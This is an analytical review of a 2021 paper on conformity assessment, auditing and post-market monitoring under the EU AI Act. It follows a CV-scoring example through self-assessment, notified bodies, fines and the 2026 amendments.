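# Mökander, Axente, Casolari and Floridi on conformity assessment and auditing in the EU AI Act

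## The 2021 draft AI Act and the paper written about it

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence (AI). The European Commission, the EU's executive, published the proposal (the draft Act) on 21 April 2021. No other major economy had yet tried to write a single law for AI across all sectors. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, changed the text and adopted it in 2024 (the Act). They amended it in 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that the Parliament's researchers keep up to date.

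Mökander, Axente, Casolari and Floridi (2021), working in Britain and Italy, asked what part auditing would play in the proposed AI Act. Their paper, *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*, relies only on the Commission's draft, which differs from the adopted law in its article numbers and some of its vocabulary. For example, the draft calls an organisation that uses an AI system in its work a "user", while the Act calls it a "deployer".

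### The authors and their interests

Jakob Mökander, the main author, was a doctoral researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information and digital ethics, held posts at the same institute and at the Alan Turing Institute in London. Federico Casolari, a specialist in EU law, was in the Department of Legal Studies at the University of Bologna. Maria Axente listed her affiliation as the UK's All-Party Parliamentary Group on AI, where she sat on the advisory board.

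The journal *Minds and Machines* received the manuscript on 3 August 2021, little more than three months after the Commission published the draft. It accepted the article on 14 October, published it online on 5 November and included it in its 2022 volume. The article is therefore an early reading of the law, written before the negotiations that followed.

Mökander and colleagues disclose in the footnotes that Floridi sat on the High-Level Expert Group on AI, an advisory group the Commission set up in 2018, and on the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which advised the UK government. They also disclose that the drug company AstraZeneca paid for Mökander's doctoral studentship, and they declare no conflict of interest.

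The first of these roles is the most relevant to the paper. The expert group wrote ethics guidelines in 2019, and the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum*, which introduces the draft Act, traces the draft's requirements for high-risk systems to those guidelines. One of the four authors had therefore served on the body whose work the Commission was turning into law. Axente's affiliation is also incomplete. Carnegie Council's *Maria Axente*, a speaker profile that features an event from April 2021, gives her job as responsible AI lead at PwC United Kingdom. PwC is an accounting and consulting firm, and such firms stand to gain work if AI auditing grows. These ties are relevant to the paper's recommendation of more auditing, though they don't count against its reasoning, which anyone can check against the legal text.

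### What the draft Act would have regulated

The European Commission sorted uses of AI by risk and set different duties for each level. It listed three levels in the memorandum: unacceptable risk, high risk, and low or minimal risk. In its public notice of the same draft, *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021), it listed four because it split the lowest level in two, but this made no substantive difference.

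The top tier covered practices that the Commission wanted to ban. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a summary of the draft, gives the example of a talking toy that encourages children to do dangerous things. The Commission also wanted to ban social scoring by public authorities and live facial recognition by police in public places. But Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius point out in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that member states could still allow such facial recognition for purposes such as finding missing children, preventing a terrorist attack or tracking down suspects in serious crimes.

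The draft placed no duties on systems at the other end, such as spam filters and AI in video games, and the Commission expected the vast majority of AI systems to be of this kind. Their makers could sign up to voluntary codes of conduct. A small group of systems between the harmless and the high-risk had a duty of openness. The maker of a chatbot, for instance, had to make sure that people knew they were talking to a machine.

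Most of the draft dealt with high-risk systems, which had to meet set requirements before companies could sell them. A system could count as high-risk in two ways.

The first way an AI system could be high-risk was as a safety component of a product that already needed an outside safety check under EU law. AI in robot-assisted surgery is an example. The draft would not have applied directly to cars and aircraft, because older and more detailed laws govern them. Instead, lawmakers were to take its requirements into account when they next wrote rules for those sectors.

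The second way was through a list in Annex III of the draft, which named uses of AI in eight areas: biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democracy. The list included software that scores exams and software that ranks job applicants. The Commission called these systems "stand-alone" because they are not part of a regulated product, and said they mainly posed risks to fundamental rights. It could later add uses within the eight areas but could not add new areas.

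In both cases, a system's treatment depended on its intended purpose. The same text-sorting technique would be high-risk in a tool for screening job applications but subject to no duties in a spam filter.

### What providers had to do

Nearly all the duties fell on the provider: the company or public body that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. Take a firm that sells software for ranking job applicants. Under the draft it would have had to:

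- run a risk management process for as long as the system is in use, looking for known and foreseeable risks and reducing them;
- use training and test data that are relevant, representative, free of errors and complete;
- write technical documentation that sets out the system's purpose, the main design choices and the assumptions behind them;
- build the system so that it keeps automatic logs of its operation;
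- give the employers who buy it clear instructions, including information about its accuracy and about circumstances in which it may be risky to use;
- design it so that people can oversee it effectively;
- reach a suitable level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

The firm also needed a quality management system, with written procedures for designing, testing and documenting its products. It had to plan for post-market monitoring, the continuing collection and review of evidence on how a system performs once customers are using it. If something went seriously wrong, the firm had to tell the authorities.

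The European Commission described these as minimum requirements that many careful companies already met, and noted that more than 350 organisations had tested the guidelines behind them. The employer in this example had far fewer duties than the provider. It had to follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius saw this as a weakness because an employer could exercise little human oversight without breaking any rule if the provider's manual asked for little.

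### The product-safety model

The Commission adapted these procedures from EU product safety law rather than designing them for AI. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius found that much of the draft's wording comes from a 2008 EU decision on product safety, and the approach behind it goes back to 1985. Lawyers call this system the New Legislative Framework. It covers products such as lifts, medical devices, protective equipment and toys.

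The law itself contains only essential requirements, which are general aims, such as that a toy must not endanger the children who use it. They do not specify how strong a trampoline's frame has to be.

To find out how to satisfy the law, a maker can use a harmonised standard, a technical document that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. Trampolines have one standard (EN 71-14:2018) and chemistry sets have another (EN 71-4:2013). A maker who follows the standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities presume that the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Makers may instead work out their own way to comply, but few have reason to, since following the standard is cheaper and legally safer, even though a copy usually costs a few hundred euros.

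Before selling the trampoline, the maker must show that it meets the requirements, a step called conformity assessment. For some products the maker carries out the assessment alone, a procedure called internal control. For others the law requires approval from a notified body, an independent organisation, usually a private certification firm, that a member state has accredited. The maker chooses which notified body to hire. They range from the large German and Austrian TÜV groups to specialists such as the Dutch Liftinstituut, which certifies lifts. No public authority approves the product at this stage, whereas an agency must assess medicines before a company can sell them. The reasoning behind the framework is that the manufacturer knows the design and the production process best.

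The maker then draws up a declaration of conformity, a formal statement that the product meets the law, and puts the CE marking on the product. The marking is the maker's own claim, in some cases backed by a notified body's approval, although people sometimes mistake it for an official seal of quality. It allows the maker to sell the trampoline throughout the EU without separate approval in each country.

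Each member state has market surveillance authorities that check products already on sale and can act against those that break the rules.

Under the draft Act, the applicant-ranking software goes through the same stages as the trampoline. The requirements listed above serve as the essential requirements. The Commission expected harmonised standards for AI in 2024 or 2025. The provider carries out a conformity assessment (for most stand-alone systems, without an outside assessor), draws up the declaration, applies the CE marking and can then sell the software across the EU. The draft also adds a public EU database in which providers must register stand-alone systems.

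Free movement was a main purpose of the draft. The Commission based it mainly on the EU treaty article on the internal market, and argued in the *Explanatory Memorandum* that national AI laws, which some member states were already considering, would split up that market. Uniform rules can stop a country from protecting its people more strictly than the EU does, which was one of the main worries of Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius.

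They also doubted that the model suits AI, and their reason deserves some weight. If providers in practice follow the standards rather than the text of the law, standards bodies in effect make many of the rules. These bodies are private associations, consumer groups struggle to find the money and expertise to take part in their work, and the European Parliament has no binding veto over the standards they produce. That is tolerable for trampolines, even though someone must decide how much risk to a child is acceptable, but it is harder to accept when a standard has to define fair treatment of job applicants. The Commission argued that the arrangement was flexible because providers could choose the technical means of meeting the law and adjust them as the technology changed. That is a good argument for leaving technical detail out of the law, but a weaker one for leaving the choice of values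 to standards bodies.

### The paper's questions and its thesis

Mökander and colleagues wrote partly for companies that would have to comply, and they organised the practical side of their inquiry around three questions: whether the thing being evaluated is a piece of software or the organisation that makes it, which criteria apply, and who does what in the process. Their more theoretical aim was to apply research on AI auditing to the draft while lawmakers could still change it. They worked from the legal text and earlier literature, and did not audit any systems themselves.

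Mökander, Axente, Casolari and Floridi argue that the draft Act amounts to a plan for a Europe-wide system of AI auditing, although it seldom uses the word. They treat both conformity assessment before sale and post-market monitoring as forms of audit. If they are right, lawmakers and companies can learn from existing research on how audits succeed and fail.

Mökander, Axente, Casolari and Floridi call the Commission's draft a good starting point. They reject the complaints of some critics that it would stifle innovation and of others that it left the big technology companies almost untouched. They also name seven places where the text needed work, and they put the most stress on the vague criteria and the weak safeguards where providers check their own systems.

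## The authors' case that the Act creates a system of AI auditing

Whether the draft Act amounts to a plan for AI auditing depends on what counts as an audit. Mökander and colleagues define auditing as a structured process that checks an entity's present or past behaviour and performance against relevant principles, regulations and norms. They adapted this definition from *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) by Miles Brundage and colleagues, which dealt with audits of organisations, and widened it to include people and technical systems. An audit of a hiring tool could therefore cover the software, the company that built it, the manager who approved its release and the recruiter who uses it.

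An audit also needs a baseline fixed in advance. For example, a company that publishes a code of conduct can use an audit to show that it has followed the code. The definition of auditing does not mention an auditor.

With that definition in hand, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. An audit is any structured process that checks behaviour or performance against a fixed set of norms.
2. Conformity assessment checks a high-risk system, and the company behind it, against the draft's requirements before sale.
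3. Post-market monitoring checks the system against the same requirements for as long as customers use it.
4. The draft gives named bodies the job of carrying out, supervising and recording these checks.
5. So the draft sets up a Europe-wide system of AI auditing, under another name.

Steps 2 to 4 mostly describe the legal text, so a critic has to either dispute step 1 or accept the conclusion and question its significance. The draft uses the word "audit" mostly in the annexes. Under Annex VII, for example, notified bodies carry out periodic audits of a provider's quality management system.

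### Translating the legal terms

Mökander and colleagues match each legal procedure to a term from the audit literature. Internal control, in which the provider assesses its own system, is "akin to" an internal audit. Assessment by a notified body resembles an external audit. Post-market monitoring follows the logic of continuous auditing, in which checks continue while the system is running. Benjamin Cedric Larsen made a stronger claim in his March 2022 summary of the paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, where he called internal assessment "equivalent to" an internal audit.

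They also sort audits by what the auditor examines. A functionality audit examines the reasons for using an AI system, a code audit reviews its source code, and an impact audit investigates what effects its outputs have and how severe and common they are. They argue that conformity assessment has elements of functionality and code audits, while monitoring adds the impact audit. This addition matters most for systems that keep learning after sale, because an earlier check may no longer describe the software in use.

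Take the applicant-ranking software again. Suppose that it gives each CV a score, that a supermarket chain uses the scores to decide whom to interview, and that the provider has assessed it by internal control. An auditor who wanted to understand the product would ask questions like these:

| Audit question | Where to find the answer | Kind of audit |
|---|---|---|
| What is the software for? | Statement of intended purpose, in the technical documentation | Functionality |
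| How does a CV become a score? | Development methods, design choices and assumptions, in the technical documentation | Code, in part |
| Did the firm test it properly, and who was responsible? | Test procedures and staff responsibilities, in the quality management system | Audit of the organisation |
| Does the supermarket know how far to trust the scores? | Instructions for use | Functionality |
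| What happens to applicants in real hiring rounds? | Logs, data from the supermarket and the provider's analysis of them | Impact |
| Who vouches for the answers? | The provider, in its declaration of conformity | The audit's result |

The match is good but weak in two places. The provider has to state the software's purpose and justify its main design choices, but it doesn't have to show that scoring job applicants by machine is a sensible idea, which a full functionality audit would examine. The provider also has to describe how the software works, but nobody has to read the code line by line.

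### Monitoring after the sale

Much of a CV scorer's effect on people appears only in use, so monitoring is important to the auditing argument. It starts with a plan made before the sale. The plan is part of the technical documentation under the current wording, given in *Article 72* by the AI Act Service Desk, which the Commission runs to help companies comply. A provider without a plan therefore has incomplete documents and cannot properly finish its conformity assessment. The monitoring must be proportionate to the technology and its risks.

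The Act originally gave the Commission the power to impose a common template for the plan. The 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), removed that power to give providers more flexibility. It instead requires the Commission to publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. The main duties for CV scorers apply from 2 December 2027, so a provider that waits for the template may have only three months to prepare its plan.

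Next, the firm has to build the plan into its quality management system. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 17* lists thirteen things the system must contain, including procedures for setting up and maintaining monitoring, procedures for reporting serious incidents, record-keeping, and a framework that sets out the responsibilities of managers and staff. In the example, someone at the firm must be responsible for reviewing what comes back from the supermarket.

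The data that comes back includes the software's automatic logs, which here might record the time, the software version and the score for each CV. The contract determines who holds the logs. As Mökander and colleagues read the draft, it can be the provider, the user or a third party, such as a hosting company. If the scorer runs on the supermarket's own servers, the provider may hold no logs, but it remains responsible for ensuring that the software generates them.

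The provider can't monitor much without the supermarket's cooperation. The software might mark down people with gaps in their work history, most of them women who took time off to raise children. The provider knows how the scoring works and the supermarket knows who applied, who got an interview and who complained, so neither is likely to see the pattern alone. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data "actively and systematically", but these are data that deployers "may" provide. Article 26 partly fills this gap by obliging deployers to monitor the system and, where relevant, inform the provider. A prudent provider would still write data-sharing into the sales contract. Where relevant, the provider must also study how its system interacts with other AI systems, which might include a chatbot that applicants use to write their CVs.

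Under the legal definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, the purpose of monitoring is to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action. If the provider finds that the problem with career gaps breaks the law's requirements, it must fix the software at once or withdraw it from the market.

Post-market monitoring is an impact audit only up to a point. Article 72 requires the provider to evaluate whether its system still complies with the legal requirements, whereas an impact audit assesses the system's effects on people, lawful or not. Mökander and colleagues partly concede this in a footnote, where they suggest adding elements of impact auditing to the monitoring plan, such as "oversight programs" that check a system's outputs continuously, and note that the draft doesn't mention this option. The footnote is hard to reconcile with their main text,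 which says that monitoring already includes impact auditing. Monitoring is probably better read as supplying the material for an impact audit without requiring anyone to carry one out.

### Who does what

A system of auditing also needs institutions. The paper diagrams them, showing the route a stand-alone system takes when it goes to an outside assessor.

At the EU level, the Commission manages the public database of stand-alone systems and gives each notified body an identification number. It also chairs the European Artificial Intelligence Board, where representatives of the Commission and the member states share good practice and agree on recommendations. Each member state appoints a supervisory authority, which examines the organisations that apply to become notified bodies and approves those that have the structure, competence and resources for the work. The supervisory authority does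 not assess AI systems itself.

A notified body then examines the provider's quality management system and the technical documentation for each product, and issues a certificate if both meet the requirements. The provider has to give the body timely access to whatever it needs, which can include source code that the assessors must keep confidential. The provider also reports serious incidents to the national surveillance authority. If an EU institution rather than a supermarket used the CV scorer, the European Data Protection Supervisor would act as the surveillance authority.

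Mökander and colleagues point out that, in audit language, a notified body could equally be called an "auditing body", and the authority that approves it acts as an accreditation body. They acknowledge that their diagram simplifies the draft Act by showing relationships as one-way when they run both ways in practice. They also cite the UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation for the view that the necessary tools and expertise did not yet exist in 2021.

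A bigger problem with using the diagram to represent the whole system is that few stand-alone AI systems take the route it shows, which is the one that most resembles auditing in the everyday sense. For the CV scorer, no notified body is involved, and no outsider has to look at the provider's documents until an authority asks for them. The European Parliament and Council confirm in the 2026 amendment that, among the uses in Annex III, notified bodies currently work only on biometric systems.

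The draft Act did not include the AI Office, a part of the Commission that now has sole supervision of many systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose AI model or belongs to the same corporate group as its maker. If a large model developer sold a CV scorer built on its own model, the AI Office would supervise it and receive its incident reports, whereas a small firm that built the same tool on somebody else's model would answer to a national authority. When a system under the Office's supervision needs an outside assessment, the Office is responsible for it, but notified bodies do the work and the provider pays them.

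### Audits that go beyond the law

Mökander and colleagues want this structure to allow for ethics-based audits, which check whether a company has kept its voluntary commitments. They argue that law lags behind technology and that a decision can deserve scrutiny even when it is legal. If the CV firm promised to involve disabled jobseekers in designing its software, or to limit the energy it uses, an ethics-based audit would check whether it had done so.

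Mökander and his co-authors expect companies to want audits for commercial reasons, much as food makers want nutrition labels and manufacturers want environmental certificates. A good audit helps with public relations and may win customers. The same motives also give companies a reason to cheat, and Floridi had earlier described two ways of doing so. In "ethics shopping", a company picks principles from different sources to justify what it already does. In "ethics bluewashing", it makes unsupported claims to look more ethical than it is.

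The draft Act had no rule on whether or how to check that providers of lower-risk systems kept to their voluntary codes of conduct. Mökander and colleagues call this a missed opportunity. They propose an independent entity that would authorise organisations to carry out ethics-based audits, perhaps using the same structure that approves notified bodies. They reject the objection that compulsory checks would make the codes compulsory, arguing that a company could remain free not to adopt a code but still have to prove that it follows any code it announces.

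That reply seems right, and it deals well with bluewashing, because a firm that claims to consult disabled jobseekers would have to produce the evidence. It does much less about ethics shopping. A company that has picked its principles to fit its existing conduct will easily pass an audit against them. Somebody would have to judge the principles themselves to catch this, but the proposed entity would approve auditors rather than codes.

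Lawmakers did not take up the proposal. Article 95 of the Act keeps the codes voluntary. It encourages "governance mechanisms" to go with them, and clear objectives with indicators to measure progress, which an auditor could use. But it creates no body to authorise ethics auditors, and the Commission does not have to evaluate how well the codes work until August 2028. The 2026 amendment changed only the article's paragraph on the needs of small companies, which now also covers somewhat larger ones.

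### Whether internal control is an audit

CEN/CLC JTC 21, a joint committee of two European standards bodies, chose a narrower definition of auditing in *prEN 18286* (2025), its draft standard for Article 17. It defines an audit as a "systematic and independent process" for gathering evidence and evaluating it objectively. The definition allows internal audits, which an organisation may carry out itself, so independence can't mean that auditors must come from outside the company. In ordinary corporate practice, it means that internal auditors do not check their own work.

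Internal control, the procedure set out in Annex VI of the Act, doesn't require an independent assessor. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17, examines its own technical documentation to see whether the product meets the requirements, and verifies that its design process and monitoring match the documentation. Nothing in Annex VI prevents the engineer who built a CV-scoring system, for example, from doing all of this. The thirteen elements of a quality management system listed in Article 17 don't include an internal auditor or mention independence.

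A careful company may separate the roles. The draft standard lists review by independent experts as one way a provider can verify that it has dealt with risks to fundamental rights. *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, a note by the law firm CMS, describes the standard as turning Article 17 into controls that organisations "can implement and audit", which treats auditing as something a company does to its controls once it has them. But a small provider could satisfy the law with much less. The *Quality management system guideline* from AESIA, the Spanish supervisory agency, contains a self-assessment questionnaire, and an accountant would not call completing it an audit.

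The same difficulty affects the third pair in the translation, which matches the law's term "monitoring" with continuous auditing. The draft standard defines monitoring separately from auditing, as repeatedly determining the status of a system or process, and does not require it to be independent. Under these definitions, a provider that watches its own product is monitoring it, while continuous auditing would require someone else to check.

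Mökander and colleagues would probably answer that they chose a broad definition on purpose. AI researchers already use "audit" for checks that developers run themselves, including software toolkits that test a model for bias. On this view, an audit doesn't have to be independent, though independence makes it more credible. They can also point to a trade-off that they take from *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues: outside auditors lack access to a company's internal processes, so they have little influence on how it designs its systems, while insiders can see the work as it happens. But Mökander and colleagues also warn that internal auditors may collude with the people they audit, and suggest that independent third parties should sometimes audit providers' quality management systems, so they don't seem to think internal control is enough.

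This is a fair answer, but the warning about collusion assumes two parties, and there is only one when developers check their own work. Calling internal control "akin to internal audit" is therefore defensible if it means that an internal audit could be carried out at that point in the system, but it overstates what the law requires.

The definition is also so broad that the main thesis is less striking than it sounds. By the same reasoning, the EU has long had a Europe-wide system for auditing trampolines, since their makers also check them in a structured way against fixed norms. If nearly any compliance procedure counts as an audit, it is easy to show that the draft contains audits, and the term is worth using only if it prompts useful questions.

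Some of those questions are good, including who reads the result. Mökander and colleagues borrow from Brown, Davidovic and Hasan's *The Algorithm Audit* (2021) a list of three groups that might use an AI audit: regulators, the companies themselves, and others such as customers, investors and civil rights groups. For the CV scorer, internal control serves the company, and a regulator on request. A trade union that wants to know how the software treats its members gets little more than an entry in a public database.

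In a footnote, Mökander and colleagues make odd use of a warning from the audit literature, Michael Power's *The Audit Society* (1997), which describes audits as "rituals of verification" that build trust through regular procedure. They infer that the process is legitimate only if the standard outcome is positive. In context they seem to mean that a careful company should be able to meet the rules, which is reasonable, but taken literally this is a poor principle for a safety check. If almost every CV scorer passes, applicants learn almost nothing from knowing that the one that scored them passed too. A ritual can also build trust even if nobody has examined the software carefully.

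The word "audit" can mislead in a similar way. Many people know auditing from company accounts, where an outside firm signs the opinion, so a supermarket manager who hears that CV-scoring software has passed an audit will assume that someone other than the seller examined it. EU lawmakers also mostly reserve the word for checks by outsiders. Notified bodies carry out the audits in Annex VII, and the 2026 amendment allows the AI Office to appoint "independent external experts and auditors" to help it supervise companies. Mökander and colleagues wanted the law to be explicit that it was creating an auditing system, but accepted that there might be good reasons for the product-safety terms. One possible reason is that if the law had called internal control an internal audit, the CV software's provider could have checked its own product and truthfully advertised it as audited under EU law, which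 is close to what they mean by bluewashing.

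## Whether providers should assess their own systems

The AI Act doesn't require anyone outside the company to examine the CV-scoring software before it goes on sale. The main dispute about conformity assessment in the Act is whether this is a flaw or a sensible way to save resources. The answer depends partly on Article 43, which sets out who assesses what. Mökander and colleagues misread that article.

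### Two readings of Article 43

According to Mökander and colleagues, the draft AI Act let the provider of any stand-alone system choose between internal control and a notified body. Internal control was open only to a provider whose system fully complied with the draft's requirements. If the system complied only in part, or if harmonised standards did not yet exist, the provider had to use a notified body. Mökander and colleagues objected that this was "somewhat circular", because a provider can't know whether its system complies until someone has assessed it.

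Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius read the same article differently. They take it to mean that only some biometric systems could ever need assessment by a notified body under the draft Act, and that providers of all the other listed systems would assess their own.

The European Commission's wording supports Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius. It offers a choice of procedure only for systems "listed in point 1 of Annex III", the biometric area. For the other seven areas, providers "shall follow the conformity assessment procedure based on internal control", "which does not provide for the involvement of a notified body". The one exception was credit scoring by banks, which would have been part of ordinary banking supervision. The Commission repeated this position in slides for a Council working party, which specify "No involvement of notified bodies" for all other systems on the list. The slides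 are dated 12 October 2021, two days before the journal accepted the paper.

Mökander and colleagues also got the condition wrong. Under the draft, a biometric provider could use internal control if it had applied harmonised standards or common specifications, which the Commission can issue as a substitute. A provider knows which of these it has followed before it assesses its system, so the rule isn't circular. It might still wrongly believe that it had applied the whole of a standard, but that is an ordinary compliance mistake.

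Mökander et al. cite the Commission's impact assessment for the view that the assessment route depends on a system's intended use, and they mention remote biometric identification as a case that needs an outside assessor. This was enough to support the right reading, but they treat biometric identification as one example from an open-ended group and ask for criteria to decide borderline cases.

The complaint about circularity therefore fails, and a company that relied on the paper's flow chart could have prepared for the wrong procedure. But the wider worry about self-assessment is stronger than Mökander and his colleagues realised. Under the draft, the maker of a CV scorer had to carry out the conformity assessment itself, whereas they thought it could choose an outside assessor and would sometimes have to. It could pay a consultant to review its work, but the review would have had no special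 legal standing.

### Three systems and their routes

If medical device law already requires a notified body to approve software that looks for tumours in medical scans, the same body would check the draft Act's AI requirements during the same assessment. Mökander and colleagues write that no "AI specific" conformity assessment would take place in such cases. That is true only in the sense that there is no second procedure, since the AI requirements "shall be part of that assessment".

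The CV scorer takes the shortest route: internal control, whichever standards its provider has or hasn't followed.

The provider of a system that picks out faces in a crowd at a shopping centre may choose between internal control and a notified body if it has applied harmonised standards in full. If it has applied them only in part, or if there are no standards or common specifications, it must use a notified body. When the buyer is a police force, an immigration or asylum authority or an EU institution, a public authority replaces the notified body. This applies only to external assessment, so a provider that had followed the standards could assess a face recognition system for the police itself.

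The draft article let providers of remote biometric identification systems avoid an outside assessment by following standards. The Commission had nevertheless presented these systems as the exception that would go to an outside assessor, both in the explanatory memorandum and in recital 64, part of the draft's introductory text. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius noticed that the Commission hoped to have standards ready before the law applied, so notified bodies approved specifically under the AI Act might never be needed. If the standards are still missing when the duties for such systems begin in December 2027, every provider of a face recognition system of this kind will need an outside assessment.

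A system may also need a second assessment later. Article 43 requires one after a "substantial modification", but changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment don't count. If the CV firm wrote at the start that it would retrain its software every month on new hiring data, retraining within the limits it described would not trigger a new assessment. This exemption is sensible, because a learning system would otherwise need constant reassessment. But it gives the provider a reason to describe future changes broadly, and under internal control nobody else reviews the description before sale.

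### The Commission's case for internal control

The European Commission defended self-assessment as a starting point because AI regulation was at an early stage, the sector was changing quickly, and auditing expertise was only beginning to build up. Professional certifiers knew a lot about the safety of machines and lifts, but the risks of a hiring tool are different. A certifier who doesn't know how to test for discrimination would add cost and delay and give buyers unjustified confidence.

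Mökander and colleagues add that insiders have an advantage over outside auditors because they can intervene early in development. If a CV scorer learns from ten years of a company's hiring decisions, the time to check whether those decisions were fair is before training, when an outside assessor is unlikely to be involved.

The Commission also gave itself the power, under Article 43(6), to move any of the other listed systems to outside assessment without a new law, though Parliament or the Council can object. When deciding, the Commission must consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

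The Commission may require outside assessment once certifiers have the capacity, but certifiers have little reason to train people for work that the law doesn't require. This circle is different from the one in the paper. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius make the related point that notified bodies explain rules to companies and tell regulators which rules are not working, so regulators lose much of that information without them. Certifiers will learn about AI by assessing medical devices and other products, which may partly break the circle, but it is less clear that experience with tumour detection prepares anyone to judge a hiring tool.

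The Commission also described internal checks as reasonable when combined with "strong ex-post enforcement", meaning enforcement after a system is sold. By signing the declaration of conformity, the provider takes legal responsibility for compliance. It must keep the declaration and the supporting documents available to authorities for ten years, so there is a signed record if the declaration is false.

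The Commission expected each member state to need only 1 to 25 full-time staff for supervision, depending on what it already had in place. Even a staff of 25 would have to cover products from eight areas of life, approve notified bodies and investigate incidents, and it is hard to see how one person could do any of this.

### Fines

Mökander and colleagues give the maximum fine for a banned use of AI as "30,000 EUR, or 6%" of annual turnover. The figure in draft Article 71 is 30 million euros, so the paper almost certainly omits three zeros. Its own footnote correctly gives 10 million euros for supplying misleading information, a lesser offence that should not carry a larger fine than a banned use.

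Lawmakers changed the ceilings in Article 99 of the adopted Act:

| Breach | Draft Act | Adopted Act |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | €30 million or 6% of worldwide turnover | €35 million or 7% |
| Failing the data requirements (Article 10) | €30 million or 6% | €15 million or 3% |
| Failing other requirements for high-risk systems | €20 million or 4% | €15 million or 3% |
| Giving authorities misleading information | €10 million or 2% | €7.5 million or 1% |

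Under the Act, the maximum fine is the higher of the two figures for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized firms. If the CV firm had a turnover of 5 million euros and its software failed the requirement for human oversight, the maximum fine under the draft would have been 20 million euros, four times its turnover. Under the adopted Act, it would be 3% of turnover, or 150,000 euros.

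The draft figure could have destroyed the company, so some relief was reasonable. But the Commission relied on fines to keep providers honest when they assess themselves, and for a small provider that threat is now modest. A fine also deters only if someone is likely to discover the breach. If the firm thinks it has a one in fifty chance of being caught, the largest possible fine has an expected cost of 3,000 euros, far less than a careful test of the software would probably cost. An order to withdraw the product might worry the firm more, but someone would still have to discover the breach.

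### Keeping internal control but opening it up

Mökander and colleagues accept internal control but want more outside checks on it. The last of their seven gaps, called "checks and balances", is that most high-risk systems go through internal checks and the public can't see how a provider reached its conclusion. Companies under pressure to release products quickly may not take enough care without outside scrutiny. They suggest either publishing the conformity assessment process, including the trade-offs made in the design, or having independent third parties carry out ad hoc audits of a provider's quality management system. They don't expect the EU's Court of Justice to settle the matter, because its decisions on balancing rights in digital cases are too fragmented.

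Publication would cost the state little. A trade union could read why the CV firm accepted a certain error rate for applicants with career gaps, and challenge the reasoning. Rivals could read it too, and the Commission wanted to limit disclosure to the minimum people need to seek a legal remedy and authorities need to do their work. A summary of tests and trade-offs, without source code or training data, would probably address most of that concern. But it wouldn't reveal poor testing if the provider described the tests well.

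Ad hoc audits deal better with dishonesty and are practical when auditors are scarce. A tax authority doesn't inspect every return, but the possibility of an inspection affects how people fill them in. A few dozen competent auditors could have a similar effect on providers if nobody knew whom they would visit next. Mökander and colleagues don't explain who would choose the auditor, who would pay or what would trigger a visit. These details matter because an auditor whom the provider selects and pays has a reason to be lenient.

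Their example of cheating is Volkswagen, which installed software that made its diesel cars run more cleanly in emissions tests than on the road. The scandal began in September 2015 with a notice from the US Environmental Protection Agency, according to *Independence and transparency of EU expert bodies in the automobile sector* (2024). The notice followed work begun by a non-profit organisation, which had invited bids in 2012 to test German diesel cars in real driving conditions.

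The paper uses the Volkswagen emissions example to show that a large company will cheat in a conformity test. The example is a poor argument against self-assessment in particular, because cars need official approval before sale and Volkswagen obtained it. People the company had not hired exposed the cheating by measuring emissions in ordinary use. An AI provider could similarly tune a CV scorer to treat men and women equally on the test data an assessor is likely to use, while leaving its behaviour on real applications unchanged. An outside assessor who ran only the expected tests would pass it. The example therefore supports independent checks after sale, with data the provider hasn't prepared, at least as much as it supports checks before sale.

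### The case for compulsory outside audits

Other critics want to replace self-assessment. In *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act*, a Weizenbaum Institute policy paper, Berendt, Danos and colleagues (2025) argue that self-certification contradicts basic principles of independent oversight, especially in education, employment, migration and law enforcement. They also object that large companies dominate the standards bodies that write the detailed rules, and then judge for themselves whether they have followed them.

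They make five recommendations:

- compulsory independent audits by third parties;
- audits in which affected communities take part;
- repeated audits and monitoring over a system's life;
- enforceable rights and ways to obtain redress;
- more places for civil society and academics in standard-setting.

Two of the nine authors work for TÜV Informationstechnik, a certification company that could expect to gain business from the first recommendation.

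The best reason for treating a hiring tool more strictly than a trampoline is that its failures are hard to see. When a trampoline frame snaps, the owner knows and can complain. If a CV scorer ranks a woman 400th because she took three years off to raise children, she learns only that she didn't get an interview. She can't compare her score with anyone else's, and the supermarket that bought the software may be content with the candidates it did see. Manufacturers' self-assessment works tolerably for many products partly because customers find the mistakes, but the people harmed by a hiring tool are the applicants, not the employer who bought it.

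A notified body would not necessarily find them. Berendt and colleagues criticise the Act for relying too much on private governance, but most notified bodies are also private companies, and the providers they assess pay them. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius add that little is known about what notified bodies do in practice, partly because they often outsource the work. The proposal to involve affected communities partly addresses these problems. For example, people who have applied for supermarket jobs might think to test how a system treats applicants with career gaps when a certifier would not.

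### What the Act kept and what changed in 2026

Lawmakers kept the basic division in 2024. The European Commission's *Article 43*, a page on its AI Act Service Desk, gives the adopted wording, which allows a conditional choice for biometric systems and requires internal control for the other seven areas. Lawmakers dropped the special route for banks and kept the Commission's power to extend outside assessment. They also added a requirement that biometric providers use a notified body where the Commission has published a standard with a restriction, but only for the restricted part. The article includes neither of the remedies in the paper's seventh gap.

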